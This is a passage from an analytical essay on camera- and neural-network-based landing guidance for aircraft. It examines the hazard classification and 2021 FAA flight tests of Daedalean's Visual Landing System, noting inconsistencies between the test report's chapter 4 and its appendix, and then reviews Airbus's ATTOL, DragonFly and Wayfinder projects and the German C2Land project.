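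The larger problem is that a detector can also find the wrong thing. In the advisory role, a false detection is minor because the pilot sees a small picture of the supposed runway and can reject it. Nobody checks that picture on an autonomous aircraft, yet the table for autonomous aircraft has no row for false detections. Balduzzi and colleagues list locking onto the wrong runway, or onto an object that is not a runway, among the possible causes of undetected wrong guidance in the advisory role. Both errors can start with the detector, and on an autonomous aircraft either could lead to a catastrophic failure.

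The runway database is part of the answer, because the software accepts a detection only if it lies close to a listed runway. This rules out a stretch of motorway far from any airport, but not a taxiway beside the runway or a parallel runway. Level D would be justified in an autonomous aircraft only if another function, developed to level A, confirmed that the system had identified the right runway, and the table does not include such a function.

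Balduzzi and colleagues also list the crew selecting the wrong runway as one cause of wrong guidance. A pilot who has made this mistake is poorly placed to catch it, because the guidance leads accurately to the runway they chose.

Paul and colleagues, by contrast, assume DAL A for their hypothetical system for aligning an aircraft with the runway after touchdown, both in a version where a person can override the autopilot and in one with no person at all. They chose this level to set themselves a demanding research case and did not derive it from a hazard analysis. Still, it is a reasonable starting point for an aircraft rolling fast along a runway. Someone who is already steering can disregard a bad display, whereas someone supervising an autopilot has to recognise the error, decide to intervene and take control, perhaps within a second or two.

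### Whether the pilot would notice

The milder failure class for the advisory role depends heavily on the pilot catching errors, and the permitted failure rates give a rough idea of how reliably the pilot must do so. On a light single-engine aircraft, a major failure is allowed to happen a hundred times as often as a catastrophic one. If every unnoticed guidance error led to a crash, the pilot would have to catch 99 errors in 100 to keep crashes within the catastrophic limit. On a commuter aircraft, the pilot could miss only one in 10,000. Regulators don't do the calculation this way, and many unnoticed errors would cause nothing worse than an untidy landing.

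Balduzzi and colleagues put human–machine interaction and supporting evidence for each failure class outside the project's scope, and they did not measure how well pilots notice wrong guidance. The FAA staff at the Florida tests had instructions to record any human-factors concerns, but people watching a prototype for mistakes are unusually alert. An owner whose display has been right on the last 200 approaches may accept its guidance without checking it, a tendency human-factors researchers call automation bias. A fair test would let pilots build trust in the display in a simulator, make the guidance drift low on one approach, and record how far they descended before they stopped following it.

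Geometry shows what a pilot would have to notice if the display indicated a 3° path while the aircraft was on a 2° one. Two nautical miles out, the aircraft would be 129 metres up instead of 194, and a 1,200-metre runway would look about a third shorter from top to bottom than it should. That may be enough to make a pilot suspicious on a familiar runway, but an unfamiliar one would be hard to distinguish from a 730-metre runway seen from the correct path.

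The horizon is a better guide because the point where the aircraft should land appears below it by almost exactly the glide angle, however long or wide the runway is. A pilot who can see the horizon can therefore notice when the runway sits too high in the view. In 4-kilometre visibility, the pilot can't see the distant horizon. The weather limit may be good enough for the camera, but it leaves the pilot without the most useful cue for checking the camera.

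Runway width can mislead pilots as well as the camera. A narrow runway looks like a wide one seen from higher up, so a pilot who expects a wider runway feels too high and tends to descend. If the database also lists the runway as wider than it is, the displayed height will be too great and will seem to confirm the pilot's false impression of being too high.

Pilots could settle such doubts by checking the display against equipment on the ground. Many airports have a precision approach path indicator, a row of lights beside the runway that change between red and white to show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. Balduzzi and colleagues designed the VLS to work without such lights or an ILS. The display is therefore most useful at airports that lack this equipment, where pilots have little else to check it against.

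A pilot in daylight VMC does not need the VLS to land. Pilots of light aircraft land every day by looking outside, and that view doesn't depend on the camera, the network or the database. If the system locks onto a river or a road, a pilot who looks up will easily see the mistake. If the guidance disappears, the pilot continues to fly by the outside view. The outline drawn on the camera image provides another check, and the guidance ends while there is still time to correct the path or abandon the landing.

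This is a good answer for large errors and for guidance that disappears. It is less convincing for an error that grows slowly over a minute while the needles stay centred, because the pilot has to divide attention between the display and the view outside. It also fits poorly with the purpose of the VLS, because it relies on pilots to catch the system's errors when Balduzzi and colleagues want the system to reduce pilots' own landing errors in good weather. They cite a European finding that perception is the highest-scoring human risk factor in accidents to small aeroplanes.

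The two positions are compatible if pilots and the network tend to make mistakes on different landing approaches. Each can then correct the other, and the combination is safer than either alone. The benefit shrinks if pilots stop judging for themselves once they have a display, or if the same glare or haze affects both. The major classification is plausible for a pilot who uses the display as a second opinion, but there is no evidence yet that pilots would keep using it that way.

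### Safety equipment that the rules do not require

The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) provides a simpler approval route for equipment that no federal regulation requires and that is intended to measurably increase safety. A US manufacturer can obtain approval for the design and its production if the equipment is a minor change to the aircraft's approved design and its failure condition is minor. A separate part of the policy covers other failure conditions.

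The policy extended an approach that the FAA had first tried with angle-of-attack indicators, which help pilots avoid stalling. According to the FAA (2022), the policy applies to avionics, electronic instruments, displays and mechanical equipment on small aeroplanes and helicopters. Flying's *New FAA Policy Encourages the Use of Safety Equipment* says the policy aims to make such equipment cheaper and easier for private pilots to obtain. In *Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)*, the FAA says that it intends to standardise the approval process, not to bypass certification or reduce its oversight.

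AVweb's *FAA Eases Safety Gear Approvals* gives traffic advisory systems, terrain warnings, attitude indicators and autopilots as examples. Autopilots are a surprising inclusion, but they fit the principle that the consequences of failure matter more than the technology. AVweb also notes that approval makes a device eligible for installation but does not authorise anyone to install it. A major modification to the aircraft may still need its own approval, and mounting a camera under a wing could count as one.

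One aim of Daedalean's project with the FAA was to inform future requirements for neural networks in this category. However, the guidance display does not meet the policy's condition that a failure be minor, because Balduzzi and colleagues class undetected wrong guidance as major. In their analysis, runway detection alone does meet the condition. A firm could therefore aim first for a display that outlines runways on a camera image and leaves the pilot to judge the approach. Adding needles that show deviation from the glide path would disqualify the product from the simpler route, even if the same camera and computer ran both functions.

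Optional equipment can also change what pilots are willing to attempt. A pilot with a VLS might continue an approach at dusk or in haze when they would otherwise have turned back. The network would then be outside its operating limits when the pilot was least able to see that it was wrong, and neither its approval as optional equipment nor its major failure class would reflect the risk.

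## The 2021 landing tests in Florida with the FAA

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated the VLS to the FAA on two flights along Florida's Atlantic coast. Mike Keirnan of Avidyne, a maker of cockpit displays, flew an experimental Cessna 182, a single-engine, four-seat aeroplane. Daedalean invited David Sizoo and Ross Schaller of the FAA aboard to watch the system's output.

Balduzzi and colleagues wrote the detailed account of the flights, which the FAA published as report DOT/FAA/TC-21/48. All sixteen authors wrote it for Daedalean, the firm that built the system, so the same company also analysed the data and judged the result. One of them, Luuk van Dijk, founded the company. The FAA sponsored the work, but according to a notice at the front, the findings are the authors' own and the report is not FAA policy.

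### The aircraft and the runways

A camera under the right wing fed images to an onboard computer. The results appeared on a tablet in the cabin and on an Avidyne cockpit display, and a video call relayed them to Daedalean's team and more FAA staff on the ground. The computer also stored the images, the system's output and the aircraft's GPS position.

| Runway | Length and width | Earlier approaches for training data | Approaches on 31 March |
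|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 975 × 23 m | 25 | 4 |
| Vero Beach 12L | 1,068 × 23 m | None | 4 |
| Vero Beach 12R | 2,229 × 32 m | None | 3 |
| Sebastian 23 | 1,226 × 23 m | 2 | 7 |
| Melbourne 9L | 1,829 × 46 m | 4 | 2 |

The networks did not learn during the flights, so the VLS could not improve at a runway by approaching it repeatedly. Vero Beach was new to the system, but Daedalean had already collected about 20,000 images in the area for these tests, over three two-hour flights, and Vero Beach is only about ten nautical miles from Sebastian. Success there is good evidence that the networks could handle a new runway in flat coastal Florida, but much weaker evidence that they could handle one in a mountain valley.

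Daedalean asked the FAA observers to note whether the box and lines on the screen lay on the runway, how far away the runway was when the system detected it, and whether the outline jittered or disappeared. It also asked them to judge whether the guidance was reasonable and matched the Avidyne display. The comparison with the Avidyne display may have been a weak check, because that display showed the VLS's own output.

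### Eighteen approaches or twenty

The report's summary gives a total of eighteen approaches, but chapter 4 describes twenty, with nine on the first flight and eleven on the second. The summary probably leaves out the landing at Melbourne that ended each flight. According to chapter 4, one of those two landings was the only approach on which the VLS failed to detect any runway.

Appendix A, which plots the data from the approaches, also has twenty, but it puts eleven on the first flight and nine on the second, the reverse of chapter 4. The appendix may have swapped the two flights, because approaches 2, 4, 6 and 8 had trouble on its second flight and on chapter 4's first. But a swap would not explain why the appendix assigns all nine approaches of its second flight to Vero Beach 12R. Chapter 4 has only three approaches to that runway, none of them on the first flight.

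Most of these discrepancies are careless record-keeping, but one affects the safety assessment. According to chapter 4, the VLS gave no guidance on approaches 6 and 8, which would be a minor failure. According to the appendix, it tracked something outside the runway on approach 6 and gave wrong guidance, and it failed in a similar way on approach 8. Wrong guidance without a warning is a major failure. The flight descriptions below follow chapter 4.

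### The afternoon flight

The first flight left Melbourne at 12:37 p.m. in clear weather with a few clouds. On the first approach, a 4° descent to runway 10 at Sebastian, guidance began about 1.9 nautical miles out, close to the 2-mile limit. The guidance stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track for most of the way down. Runway 10 had by far the most training data.

On approaches 2 and 4, the pilot made random, hard turns away from the correct course to try to make the VLS lose the runway. The VLS lost it, then found it again after a few seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute this to the computer's speed, since it could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds, or about once every eight camera images. Between detections, the software predicted the runway's position in the image from the image's rotation, and in a hard turn the prediction could be too far off to match the next detection.

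A slow detector also delays recovery. If the detector has a 5% miss rate and locking on requires five detections in a row, locking on takes just under a second at the camera's full rate. With one detection attempt every 1.4 seconds, it takes about eight seconds, during which a light aircraft at 65 knots covers about 270 metres.

Daedalean predicts that better hardware will make these losses "highly unlikely", which is plausible. The team could have tested this by replaying the recorded images of the turns through a faster computer on the ground, but Balduzzi and colleagues report no such test. They also write that the networks ran in real time on the development computer without any compression, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that skipped most of the images.

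At Vero Beach, the VLS worked well on two of the four approaches to runway 12L. On approaches 6 and 8, it detected several runways, and the parallel runway 12R, which is wider and twice as long, came into view first. The system never established a track on 12L, and according to chapter 4, it withheld guidance because its uncertainty was so high. A production version would show the pilot every runway it had detected and ask which one to use, but the prototype could not yet do this.

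While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the VLS briefly tracked a river crossed by two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues argue in their safety analysis that false detections can occur only near a real runway, but this case doesn't fit that argument well. Matching detections against the runway database may prevent a pilot from selecting a river as a runway, but it may not stop the tracker from following one.

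They attribute the false detections in these flights mostly to a lack of training data, and partly to a choice of settings. A detector reports an object when its confidence passes a threshold. Daedalean had chosen a lower threshold to miss fewer runways, which also made the detector mistake more rivers for runways. The flight ended with an 8° approach to Melbourne, the steepest the operating limits allow, and the VLS handled it well.

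### The evening flight

The second flight took off at 6:06 p.m. and lasted an hour and 45 minutes. The sun set at about 7:40 that evening, so it was below the 5° limit for more than a third of the flight.

The VLS performed well on all three approaches to runway 12R at Vero Beach, even when the pilot again turned hard on the second. On the first, it slightly underestimated the distance and height because the database had the wrong runway width, but the glide angle stayed within 0.3° of GPS. Such an error is much easier to detect by comparing distance with GPS than by comparing height. If the database listed a 32-metre-wide runway as 31 metres wide, the computed distance at two nautical miles would be 116 metres too short. On a 3° approach, the computed height would be only 6 metres too low, which is less than the uncertainty of the GPS reading.

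Finding this fault required a comparison with GPS, because the observers could not have seen it in the outline on the tablet. A pilot using the VLS during a GPS outage could not make that comparison.

Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system did well on runway 12R at Vero Beach "despite the challenging conditions", and that the first few approaches had severe glare with the sun in the camera's view. Such glare is doubtful on 12R. A runway's number is its compass heading divided by ten, so an aircraft landing on 12R flies southeast, and at the end of March the evening sun is almost due west. The sun would have been behind the camera, lighting the runway favourably. Runway 23 at Sebastian points southwest, much closer to the sun, and the report's picture of glare comes from approach 4, the first one there. The light at Vero Beach probably wasn't a challenge, though the hard turns on approach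 2 were.

On the first approach to runway 23, guidance began at 1.4 nautical miles. This distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above 1 mile on all seven approaches. At 65 knots, guidance that ends at the 0.3-mile limit lasts about 89 seconds if it starts at 1.9 miles and about 39 seconds if it starts at 1 mile. Balduzzi and colleagues considered the guidance useful even on the last approach, when the runway was barely visible in the camera image.

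Fading light explains the decline over the seven approaches, but it may not explain all of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 miles. Daedalean had flown 25 training approaches to runway 10 and only two to runway 23. Glare, the height of the sun and the amount of training data changed together, so their effects cannot be separated using these flights.

The last landing, at Melbourne, was in low light well outside the operating limits. The detector found no runway, and the VLS never engaged.

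### Which failures these were

Balduzzi and colleagues link two of the problems to failure conditions in their hazard analysis: the temporary loss of guidance on the first flight and the wrong runway width on the second. The table's entries for the remaining problems are based on Balduzzi and colleagues' definitions.

| What happened | Failure condition | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance disappeared for a few seconds in hard turns | Loss of guidance, without a warning | Minor |
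| No guidance to 12L, according to chapter 4 | Missed runway | Minor |
| Wrong guidance to a track outside the runway, according to the appendix | Wrong guidance, without a warning | Major |
| The system tracked a river | False runway detection | Minor |
| Distance and height were too low because of the database | Wrong guidance, without a warning | Major |
| No runway detected at Melbourne after sunset | None, because the landing was outside the operating limits | None |

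The two problems that Daedalean analysed count as failures "without a warning" because the monitors that should have given one did not exist yet.

The width error was small, and no pilot would have crashed because of it. It counts as a major failure because that class covers all the possible effects of undetected wrong guidance, including those of much larger errors. A light single-engine aircraft is allowed no more than one major failure per 10,000 flight hours. The prototype had at least one in 3.25 hours. Nobody holds a prototype to that standard, and correcting the database entry removes one fault, but the comparison gives an idea of how far the system was from meeting it.

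A wrong number in an ordinary database caused this failure. Established standards for aeronautical data already cover such errors, and better training would not have prevented this one. The hard turns showed that the computer was slow and that the tracker could not bridge the gaps. The river was the clearest case of a network error in interpreting an image.

### GPS as the measuring stick

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the VLS with GPS because they had nothing more precise, and they assumed an uncertainty of 10 metres. The angle that 10 metres represents depends on the distance. Measured from the runway threshold, it is

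- arctan(10 / 3,519) ≈ 0.16° at 1.9 nautical miles;
- arctan(10 / 556) ≈ 1.0° at 0.3 nautical miles.

The same GPS error therefore produces an angular error about six times larger at the end of the approach than at the start. Agreement to within 0.3° is meaningful at 1.9 miles, but an observer at the threshold could not confirm it at 0.3 miles with this equipment.

The VLS measures vertical deviation from a point 1,000 metres beyond the threshold and horizontal deviation from a point 2,000 metres beyond it. Using these more distant points reduces the angular effect of GPS error. At the 0.3-mile limit, a GPS uncertainty of 10 metres corresponds to 0.37° vertically and 0.22° horizontally. GPS was therefore accurate enough to check a horizontal agreement of 0.3° all the way to the limit. Its vertical uncertainty exceeded 0.3° once the aircraft was within about 900 metres (half a nautical mile)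 of the threshold, where height errors matter most because the ground is close.

The team also corrected the GPS track of the first approach after the flight, using the altitude measured at touchdown. This is a reasonable way to remove a constant height error, and much of the error probably was constant over the 90-second descent. But the correction is exact only at touchdown, which was outside the part of the approach the team evaluated, and it cannot remove an error that changed during the descent. The correction also makes the agreement in the published plot better or worse than anyone could have seen from the cabin. A survey-grade satellite receiver with a base station at the airport can be accurate to a few centimetres, and would have resolved most of these doubts.

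In chapter 4, the 0.3° figure applies to most of one approach to Sebastian 10 and to the glide angle on one approach to Vero Beach 12R, not to the flights as a whole. The 12R result is more valuable because the network had never seen that runway. But the same approach had the wrong runway width, which shows that accurate angles are weak evidence of accurate distances.

### An unfinished prototype

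The version that flew had a slower computer than the planned product and lacked the out-of-distribution checks. However, the filter that smooths the position had extra monitoring logic, a protection missing from the design in the report. Balduzzi and colleagues do not describe this logic. It may have withheld guidance on approaches 6 and 8, but nobody can check how reliable it is without a description.

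According to the appendix, the current version, which has an out-of-distribution check, easily recognises the situation in approach 6 and gives no guidance. But if the VLS had locked onto the parallel runway, the crop would have contained a real runway, which the check would have been unlikely to reject. And if the Florida mistakes were among the false detections that Daedalean used to set the check's threshold, rejecting them afterwards is not an independent test.

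The flight software was an experimental platform running on Linux, and Daedalean did not develop it to meet DO-178C. It ran the networks on a graphics processor, which would also be difficult to certify. A product would need new hardware and software, and engineers would have to show that the networks gave the same results on them.

One goal of the project was to find out whether the VLS could serve as a backup when GPS fails or an attacker fakes its signal. The Florida flights tested this only in part, because the VLS still used GPS to help select the runway before each landing, though not for guidance. Chapter 4 describes no approach with GPS switched off. The flights also did not test whether a pilot lands better with the display than without it. The crew were studying how the system behaved, and on several approaches the pilot deliberately flew badly.

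### The verdict and the observers' complaint

According to the report's summary, "the system performed well and failure cases were well understood." The results in Chapter 4 support the claim about performance, for a prototype. The VLS gave guidance on 17 of the 20 approaches, with interruptions on two of those 17, and on five of the seven approaches to runways that were not in its training data. In later chapters, however, Balduzzi and colleagues find that the network had memorised some aspects of its training runways, and write that it needs further development for unseen ones.

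The second half of the verdict is too strong. The wrong width is well understood, and the slow detector is a good explanation for the lost locks. But the report gives two incompatible accounts of what the system displayed on the two approaches beside the parallel runway, so those are not yet well understood.

The FAA pilots observing the tests criticized the VLS for not detecting the runway in the evening, although they could see it themselves. Balduzzi and colleagues report this in one sentence and do not say which approach the pilots meant. The criticism fits the last landing at Melbourne, where the system never engaged. It could also describe the approaches to Sebastian 23, if the pilots could see the runway well before guidance began.

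Daedalean can fairly answer that the last landing was outside the operating limits, and that a blank display does little harm to a pilot who can see the runway. But the complaint still matters for a product, because the camera's view darkened before the pilots' did. A pilot who can see the runway clearly has no obvious reason to expect the system to fail, and would have to learn the limit from a manual or a warning. A warning based on the sun's angle would be simple to add.

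Daedalean's publicity was less careful than its report. In text for a video of eight of the landings, published by Future Transport News as *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021), the company describes the sharp manoeuvres as attempts to make the system lose the runway and concludes, "VLS won." According to the report, the system did lose the runway in both stress tests on the first flight, though only for a few seconds.

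In the same text, the VLS spots a previously unseen runway from "almost 5 km (3 NM)", and van Dijk repeated the figure in the company's announcement, AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022). The two distances do not agree, since 3 NM is more than 5.5 km. The longest distance in chapter 4 is 1.9 miles, on a runway the network had trained on. That distance and the 3 NM figure may describe different events, since the detector can outline a runway well before the system starts giving guidance. The distance at which guidance begins is more useful to a pilot.

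## Airbus's automatic taxi, take-off and landing under pilot supervision

Airbus let image-recognition software steer an airliner a year before the Florida tests, in which the VLS could do harm only if a pilot followed it. Airbus's ATTOL project ran from June 2018 to June 2020 and ended with an A350-1000, a long-haul widebody, taxiing, taking off and landing automatically at Toulouse while test pilots stood ready to take over.

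Airliners could already land themselves, but only on runways with the most precise grade of ILS, called Category III. Acubed counts nearly 4,000 airports that Airbus aircraft use, of which fewer than 1,000 have any ILS and fewer than 100 have Category III.

### How many landings the software flew

Airbus reported more than 500 test flights in *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020). Crews flew about 450 of them to record raw video for developing the software, and six to test automatic flight, each with five take-offs and landings. Airbus does not explain the remaining 40 or so. The software may have run during those flights without steering the aircraft, but this is a guess.

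Judging by the dates, the software made fewer than the thirty automatic landings that six flights with five landings each would give. According to Warwick, in *Airbus Looks To Autonomy Applications Beyond ATTOL Project*, the six flights took nine months and ended on 24 April 2020, so the first was in about July 2019. The first automatic take-off was on 18 December, and Airbus (2020) wrote in January that automatic vision-based taxiing and landing were still to come. At least one of the six flights therefore included no automatic vision-based landing. The December flight also had eight take-offs, not the published five per flight. The software may have flown between a handful of landings and about 25.

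Airbus says the December flight carried two pilots, two flight-test engineers and a test flight engineer. By its account, the pilots lined the aircraft up on the runway, engaged the autopilot and moved the throttle levers to the take-off setting. The aircraft then automatically kept to the centreline and raised its nose at the speed entered in the system. AirInsight reports that the pilots in Airbus's video did not interfere with the take-off roll.

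On that flight, image recognition probably only had to keep the aircraft on the centreline, because ordinary sensors measure airspeed and the speed for raising the nose had been entered beforehand. Landing is much harder, because the software has to find the runway from miles away and work out whether the aircraft is too high or too low.

### Which parts were learned

AIN's *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project* reports that the aircraft carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. AirInsight mentions additional cameras, while Business Insider writes that the project would rely heavily on the tail and landing-gear cameras that A350 pilots already use on the ground. Both could be right. Airbus's announcements do not explain which sensors influenced the steering and which only recorded data. Le Journal de l'Aviation reports that the aircraft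 used no airport instruments or satellites, but project leader Sébastien Giuliano described using only on-board technology as an aim.

The best evidence of a learned component is Acubed's description of its runway network. The network is a heavily modified Single Shot MultiBox Detector, a type of network that locates objects in an image in one pass. Its first layers extract features of the runway and its surroundings. Separate output layers use those features to draw boxes around the runway and its markings, and to estimate the distance to the runway and the aircraft's deviation from the centreline and the glide path. Acubed shares the early layers between tasks because features that have to serve several tasks are more likely to work on unfamiliar images.

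Acubed's network estimates the deviations itself, whereas Daedalean's leaves the position to conventional geometry. One part of Acubed's network draws the box and another estimates the deviations, so the box, unlike the outline in the VLS, could fit the runway perfectly while the deviations were wrong. The network also has to learn scale from its training images because it isn't given the runway's width. Acubed suggests adding runway dimensions as an input later.

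Acubed started with a few landings at Toulouse, and people had drawn boxes on only a small fraction of the images. Nobody could label distance or glide-path deviation by hand, so the engineers calculated the camera's position and orientation from the aircraft's navigation data, took the runway's coordinates from satellite imagery, and computed where the runway should appear in each image. The same data gave them the distance and the deviations. They could label hundreds of flights this way with little effort, but any error in the navigation data or runway coordinates becomes an error in the labels. A five-metre error at a distance of three kilometres is an angular error of 0.1°.

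That is large for this purpose. Acubed calls an error of 0.1° "a lot" because the full range of the glide-path signal is only 0.7° either way. While waiting for more real images, the team trained the network on images from the X-Plane flight simulator, including some from meandering approaches that no test pilot would be asked to fly. On synthetic data, the network found the runway from several miles away and usually estimated its distance to within a few percent, but its deviation estimates still needed work. Acubed says the network did "surprisingly well" on real images but gives no figure. These results predate the end of the campaign, so the version on the A350 may have been better.

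Acubed's *Wayfinder* video shows a simulated approach to Toulouse in which the network estimates "pseudo-ILS deviations", the same quantities that an ILS receiver supplies. Acubed probably chose these outputs because an airliner's autopilot can already follow them to the runway. If Airbus replaced the radio signal with the camera's estimate, it could keep control software that has landed airliners for years and change only the source of the guidance. Airbus has not confirmed this arrangement. Warwick's caption to a picture from the project describes the box around the runway as the output that guided the aircraft, which would be consistent with this arrangement if other software used the box to calculate the deviations.

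It is also unclear whether ATTOL used a radio altimeter in the last few seconds before touchdown. In an ordinary automatic landing, this instrument measures the height above the ground, and the autopilot uses that measurement to determine when to raise the nose. If ATTOL kept the radio altimeter, the system did not have to estimate height from camera images in the last few metres.

The landing guidance almost certainly used machine learning, since Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* attributes the A350's landing to AI-based image recognition that Acubed developed. There is less evidence that machine learning was used for taxiing and take-off, where the software mostly had to follow a painted line.

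### What a supervising pilot can do

Warwick's *Airbus A350 Demonstrates Fully Autonomous Vision-Based Landing* describes the April 2020 flight as closed-loop, meaning that the system's output controlled the aircraft, so the crew were the main protection against a wrong output. Airbus has said little about how they supervised the flight beyond test pilot Yann Beaufils's remark that they "monitored the aircraft", but test crews usually supervise such flights in similar ways.

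The crew agrees on abort criteria before the flight so that nobody has to debate a doubtful approach near the ground. During the approach, someone compares the software's guidance with an independent reference. Toulouse has an instrument landing system (ILS), so the crew could have displayed its radio deviations beside the camera's. Sun glare that causes camera errors doesn't affect the radio signal. If the two differ too much, the pilot presses a button on the control stick to disconnect the autopilot, then either lands by hand or goes around, adding thrust and climbing away for another attempt.

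Suppose the crew agree to disconnect when the aircraft is 0.35° off the glide path, half the signal's range. On a 3° path this is about 12% of the aircraft's height, or 117 feet at a height of 1,000 feet and 12 feet at a height of 100. The criterion gets stricter as the ground gets closer, which is what the crew want, but so does the time limit. At 140 knots on a 3° path, an airliner covers 236 feet a second and descends

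236 × sin 3° ≈ 12.4 feet a second.

| Height when the fault appears | Time to the ground at the normal rate of descent |
|---|---|
| 500 feet | 40 seconds |
| 200 feet | 16 seconds |
| 100 feet | 8 seconds |
| 50 feet | 4 seconds |

The final pull-up before touchdown adds a little time to these figures. But the pilot can't use all of it, because the aircraft keeps sinking while the pilot reacts and for some time afterwards. If v is the rate of descent, t the reaction time and a the upward acceleration once the pilot pulls back, the height lost is

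vt + v² / (2a).

If the pilot takes three seconds to react and pulls up gently, at a tenth of gravity, an aircraft descending normally loses about 61 feet. A pilot who notices the problem at 100 feet can still go around. If the fault has doubled the rate of descent, the aircraft needs about 170 feet to stop descending, so it hits the ground near the start of the runway. To prevent this, the pilot would have to react within about a second and pull up twice as hard, and the aircraft would then lose 72 feet. The real margin is smaller because the nose takes time to rise and jet engines take several seconds to reach full thrust.

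Pilot supervision therefore works well against a slow drift that begins high up, but poorly against a sudden wrong command below about 100 feet. A developer can reduce the risk from sudden commands by limiting how sharply the software may steer near the ground. Airbus has not described such limits in ATTOL, although an airliner's flight controls already prevent some extreme manoeuvres.

The danger on the runway is running off the side. An A350 that points 2° away from the centreline at 140 knots drifts sideways at about 2.5 metres a second. On a runway 45 metres wide, its outer wheels have about 16 metres to spare, so they reach the edge in a little over six seconds. The pilot can steer back or brake, but braking to a stop from that speed takes much longer than six seconds. During taxi, the aircraft moves slowly enough that braking solves most problems.

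### Why test pilots are a special case

Like the observers in Florida, ATTOL's test pilots were probably watching for mistakes. They could also prepare for particular faults, and they had to stay alert for only a few landings at a time. On the December flight, three engineers sat behind them. An airline crew has only two pilots, who may be tired after a long night flight and more prone to automation bias after hundreds of correct landings. They would probably take longer to notice a fault and to believe it was real. At the normal rate of descent, the aircraft would drop 25 feet during a two-second delay.

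ATTOL might not provide much evidence even about test pilots, because Airbus did not publish how often the pilots took over. If they never did, the flights did not test takeover. A simulator test like the one proposed above for the VLS display, with airline pilots and a sudden fault at 100 feet, would be more informative.

Airbus's announcements also give no error rates, touchdown positions or weather limits. Without them, nobody outside the company can compare the cameras with an ILS, or tell whether the software would have worked in rain, in darkness or at another airport. Airbus called the achievement "autonomous", which is generous. Arne Stoschek, who led the Wayfinder team at Acubed, told AIN that the big jump from automated to autonomous is in how a system reacts to unforeseen events, and Airbus has not described any unforeseen event on these flights.

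The flights showed that, on at least some landings, the cameras, computers and autopilot worked together fast enough to bring a large airliner onto the runway, and small guidance errors did not grow until the aircraft became uncontrollable. Recorded video could not have established this. How well so few landings support a claim about rare failures is a separate statistical question.

### C2Land used cameras to check satellites

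In 2019, the German project C2Land landed a smaller aircraft with help from cameras, but it used them for a different purpose than Airbus did. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) and TU Braunschweig used a Diamond DA42, a light twin-engine aeroplane rebuilt so that computers could move its controls. According to TUM, the German economics ministry funded the project.

The DA42 made its first automatic landing on 30 November 2016, without cameras, according to AIN (2019). It used satellite navigation with corrections from a ground station, and later from satellites. TUM believed that regulators would not certify automatic landing on satellite guidance alone. I-Connect007's *'Eyes' for the Autopilot* explains that the receiver can't always detect interference with the signal, so pilots on satellite approaches have to take over no lower than 60 metres. At 80 knots on a 3° path, a light aircraft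 reaches the ground from that height in 28 seconds.

The researchers added an ordinary camera and an infrared one to cover those last 60 metres. On 21 May 2019, the aircraft made its first automatic landing with their help at Wiener Neustadt in Austria, with test pilot Thomas Wimmer as safety pilot. According to TU Braunschweig's *Safe landings without navigation aids on the ground* (2019), the cameras monitored the satellite position, which remained the primary source. Diamond Aircraft likewise writes that the software compared camera data with GPS signals and calculated a virtual glide path.

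Such a comparison is useful because the two sources fail for different reasons, such as glare for a camera and jamming for a satellite receiver. It would also reveal a wrong runway width like the one in Florida's database. When the two sources disagree, the software cannot determine which one is wrong and can only warn the pilot or abandon the landing, so the design suits an aircraft with enough fuel and good enough weather for another attempt.

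C2Land's vision system probably did not use machine learning. I-Connect007 describes it as custom-tailored image processing, and *'Eyes' for the autopilot* (2019) lists a project paper titled "Model-based Threshold and Centerline Detection". In a model-based method, engineers specify what the runway markings look like and the software searches the image for them. The title does not rule out a neural network somewhere in the process, but C2Land is better evidence for using cameras as a safety check than for using neural networks.

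### DragonFly and the missing supervisor

Airbus's next demonstrator, DragonFly, was for emergencies in which a pilot can no longer fly the aircraft. Airbus (2026) dates its launch to November 2020, whereas Acubed gives 2022. In January 2023, Airbus (2023) announced that its subsidiary Airbus UpNext had begun testing DragonFly's automatic diversion during cruise, automatic landing and taxiing assistance on an A350-1000.

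In the diversion tests, the aircraft generated a new route that accounted for airspace, terrain and weather. Acubed writes that the aircraft could also communicate with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. Very little of this needs cameras, but vision mattered for the landing and perhaps for taxiing at Toulouse. AVweb's *Airbus Tests Pilot Assistance Technologies* reports that the crew there received audio alerts about obstacles, help with speed control and guidance to the runway on an airport map.

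Pilot supervision is a particular limitation in testing DragonFly. A test pilot can take over if the automatic landing goes wrong, but in the emergency the system is meant for, there may be nobody fit to do so. A test in which the pilot has to rescue the aircraft is therefore a failed test, even if the aircraft lands safely. The developer can argue that an imperfect landing system is still better than none when the crew is incapacitated. This argument is persuasive if the system engages only in a real emergency, which requires a reliable way of telling when the pilots can no longer fly.

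### Wayfinder's search for more varied images

Acubed meanwhile collected training images with its own Beechcraft Baron 58, a piston twin that is far cheaper to fly than an A350. It planned to collect tens of petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The engineers particularly wanted rare cases, such as an elephant on the runway, which had happened at an African airport.

In Acubed's *The Next Phase of Data Collection*, written after ATTOL and the first DragonFly work, Stoschek admits that the models had been limited to the "specific geometry and surroundings" of one location. Most of the flights had been on the US west coast, so Acubed expanded them to airports across the country. It also used synthetic images for cases it was unlikely to film, such as a solar eclipse or snow in San Francisco. This suggests that ATTOL did not prove an A350 could land almost anywhere. Acubed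 was still working on other locations well after the Toulouse landings.

Night was another gap, because a runway's painted edges are replaced after dark by rows of lights, and the approach lights in front of it come in several patterns. The team flew night missions at virtually all the local airports and trained one network on real and synthetic images of both day and night. Acubed's *Wayfinding, Day or Night* reports that the network handled both, but gives no accuracy figures. It names sun flare, cloud and rain, the conditions in which a pilot most needs help, as the next to cover.

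Acubed's *Multiple Approach Flight Imagery & Data to Automate Commercial Aircraft Landings* aims for the accuracy of a Category I ILS, the basic grade, which is also a more modest goal than landing without a pilot. Pilots normally follow a Category I signal down to 200 feet and must see the runway to continue. A system with that accuracy would guide an airliner to within 16 seconds of the ground, but the accuracy would not by itself justify an automatic touchdown.

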